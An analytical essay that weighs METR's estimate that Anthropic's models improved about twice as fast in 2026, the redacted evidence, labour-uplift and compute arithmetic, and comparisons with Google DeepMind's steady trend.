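The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

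The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
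| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

An estimate of 1.9x means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. Including newer internal models, which the public has not seen, raised the estimate from about 1.7x. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The internal models make that explanation harder to defend.

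The drop to 1.4x with all developers included is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9x exaggerates the acceleration.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks. Developers can produce training data and check answers most easily for well-specified tasks. A faster rise in scores on these tasks is good evidence that a shortage of data has not stopped progress on them, but it is little evidence of progress in skills that are slow or expensive to check.

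### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

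Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the questions that matter most here. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw it all might still disagree. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company but declined it, and a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed their work.

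METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8x and other factors would have added the rest. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The forecast is for a company that keeps buying chips, so it doesn't show that research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

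### Anthropic's own estimate in August

Anthropic had already made its own estimate in an August 2026 risk report. In May, METR (2026) had recommended that the company improve its staff surveys and also report other evidence, including more leading indicators of progress, and the August report included some such evidence. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible.

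METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version of the report implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold.

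Incentives could have pushed Anthropic's wording either way. A high figure might appeal to investors, but it also invites regulation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called during the assessment for the whole industry to slow down.

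### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled a lab's overall pace, it must have sped up the lab's researchers even more, because researchers are only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tries to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts by treating capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. It assumes that a doubling of the index's rate of increase means a doubling of the growth rate of that product. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. Let s be the share of past progress that came from algorithms and x the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. Then

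s · x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

x is 2.5 when s is two thirds, and 3 when s is one half. Cotra gives a similar range of 2.5x to 3x, then widens it to 2x to 3x because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra next assumes that labour and experimental compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function that weights them equally, and that experimental compute has grown no faster than before. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up by a factor of x requires a labour uplift of x², or 4 to 9 times.

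Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each new one takes more work. Hiring more people at the old rate no longer makes up for this, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10x, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table shows the results of the calculation, without the last step, for several values of the overall pace. The calculation assumes that two thirds of past progress came from algorithms and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

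| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.9x | 2.35x | 5.5x |
| 2x | 2.5x | 6.25x |
| 3x | 4x | 16x |

The exponent on labour matters nearly as much. Doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of 5.3x with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, down from 6.25x, and almost 16x with Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one third.

The last step could also add much more than Cotra allows. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year and that research effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace steady, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate. After three months at 2.5 times the old pace, algorithms would be about 1.5 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so research effort would have to be 1.5 times as large to keep up that pace. If chips stayed on their old trend, the labour uplift would have to be about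 14x at that point and more than 30x after six months.

Anthropic's staff now informally report about 12x, up from 4x in March. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to 10x. But METR's first trial showed how badly people can overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and six months of doubled progress would require far more than the staff report, so at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong. The difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the acceleration may be smaller or more recent, or experimental compute may have grown faster than before.

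### More chips for faster researchers

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the last of these. A researcher who can code and test ideas faster gets more out of each additional chip, so a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more chips. With Greenblatt's exponents, the value of one more chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. If AI makes labour u times as productive, that value rises, and it returns to its original level only when compute has also grown u-fold. At a constant chip price, the company should therefore increase its experimental compute in proportion to the uplift. Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI itself.

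METR's finding about training compute does not answer this, because trial runs are a separate use of chips. If Tadepalli is right, algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor as labour and compute when both grow equally, so doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of only 2.5x instead of Anthropic's 5.3x.

The weak point is the assumption that the price of compute stays constant. Extra chips for experiments have to come from new purchases, from training runs or from paying customers, and each of these gets more expensive as a lab takes more. Suppose AI made researchers four times as productive but Anthropic could only double their compute. Labour would then account for 71% of the combined effect, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 57%.

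Public spending figures don't show how much experimental compute Anthropic added. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady growth of 4x a year can't explain an acceleration, because it was already part of the old trend. If experimental compute had also been growing 4x a year, an extra factor of 2.5 within one year would mean tenfold growth. That would probably require moving a large share of chips to experiments, which wouldn't be visible in total spending because the total also includes the cost of serving customers.

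Another reply to Tadepalli does not depend on prices. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. AI would then have caused both, and METR's 80% could be right. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure, so outsiders can't tell which meaning METR intended. Because sensitivity is defined here with chips held fixed, Tadepalli's way of counting is the relevant one. It is also the better guide to what would happen if a government limited research compute, a policy Tadepalli thinks the argument supports.

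### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind published its own assessment in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the lab attributed this to more compute and more investment in the organisation. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

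That last figure measures something different from Anthropic's statistic that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code by May. Anthropic says its engineers direct Claude and review what it writes. Anthropic would count a change made this way as Claude's work, while Google would count it as one that a person steered. The two labs could therefore be working in much the same way, even though their figures seem to differ sharply.

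The indexes may also differ less than the headlines do. By the previous section's arithmetic, a 1.55x labour uplift makes overall progress only about 1.18x as fast. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, and an index that imprecise could easily fail to show an 18% speed-up. Google DeepMind's result is therefore decent evidence against a doubling at that lab, but weak evidence against a modest gain. Each lab also built its own index, and a single model above the trend could be either a lucky jump or the start of an acceleration.

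A real difference between labs is also plausible. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets a much lower speed-up than its rivals because its models are substantially worse at coding, machine learning research and acting as agents, and because its staff probably use them less. The essay adds that many of the staff may use Anthropic's models under a deal for compute, which would shrink the gap. These are an outsider's guesses, and models change quickly.

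Compute explains less, though extra chips seem to have helped with Argon, since Google DeepMind named compute as a reason for its high score. If chips alone determined how fast labs progress, a lab that was adding them should have accelerated too, unless it needed them just to stay on trend. No public figures compare how much experimental compute each lab added over the year.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His view may reflect newer models, or an executive's wish to sound as advanced as competitors. It can also be true alongside the October report, because if improvements are getting harder to find,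 a lab may need a lot of help from AI to keep progress on its old trend.

### What the growth in code can explain

Anthropic's record of merged code is a partial check on METR's result because it is a different kind of data. Code per person per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

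The table converts these figures into an overall pace. It uses Kwa's simplest assumptions, that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. It then applies Greenblatt's weights for labour, compute and algorithms. The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption that experimental compute grows in step with labour.

| Quarter | Merged code per person | Labour uplift | Overall pace, chips on their old trend | Overall pace, chips in step with labour |
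|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Early 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.4x | 1.9x |
| Spring 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.5x | 2.2x |

The extra code is not enough to explain a pace of 1.9x if chips stayed on their old trend, though it comes close if chips kept in step. AI may also have helped with work other than coding, which would narrow the gap without more chips. Kwa calculates that a speed-up of just 1.3x on that work would raise the labour uplift in spring from 2.8x to 3.2x. The first row also fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025, since it implies that coding alone would have added little at that time.

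All of these values fall if the new code is longer or less useful than the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as the middle value, which reduces an eightfold increase in output to 4.4-fold and the labour uplift to about 2x. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent rise, since AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't write much longer code. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents, which would double the overall pace if chips grew in step.

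Some of the new code is useful but doesn't bring better models any closer. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but counting them as four years of research would greatly exaggerate their value. At METR, Kwa has seen people build tools they would never have written by hand, such as charts of how a project's tasks depend on one another and web pages for watching their agents' runs.

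### Counting discoveries in public

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Rush used public records to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries are closer to finished research than lines of code are. Because the records are public, no company can redact them and anyone can repeat the count.

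A rise in such a series may mean that more people are looking, or that each discovery takes less effort and is worth less. In a contest like the NanoGPT speedrun, records become harder to set as the easy improvements run out, so a flat rate could hide a large contribution from AI. Labs also keep many of their best algorithms secret, so the public rate could stay steady while progress inside them accelerates. To explain a rate, someone has to establish who or what made each discovery, as METR did in April when it sorted the speedrun's improvements into those made by people and those made by agents.

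### Which stages sped up

METR's assessment gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, let alone for ideation, coding, experiments and analysis. The index measures only how good the finished models are. It also can't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effects of better tools or of staff who have learned to manage agents, because all of these changed over the same year.

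A few statements from the two organisations suggest that coding contributes most to the acceleration. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the autumn, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers told METR about "signs of life". Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Those tasks include diagnosing failures, which is partly analysis. However, another Claude judged the results, and people had still chosen what to work on.

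If METR's central estimate is right, faster coding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.5 times as fast. In the imaginary 100-hour project from the first section, instant coding would give only a 1.54x speedup, and reaching 2.5x would require ideation, coding and analysis to take no time. A real lab divides its time differently and runs many projects at once, but a gain of that size still suggests that Anthropic also chose its experiments better, wasted fewer of them or had more chips to run them on. The public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. If the overall pace was 1.4x instead, faster coding might be nearly enough to explain it.

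Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents and how they allocate compute. It includes a first set of figures for Anthropic and plans for outside evaluators to monitor them. Regular compute figures that separated trial runs from final training runs would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's argument. To trace a speed-up to particular stages, a lab would also have to record how long its projects spend on each stage and how many experiments they need before they succeed.
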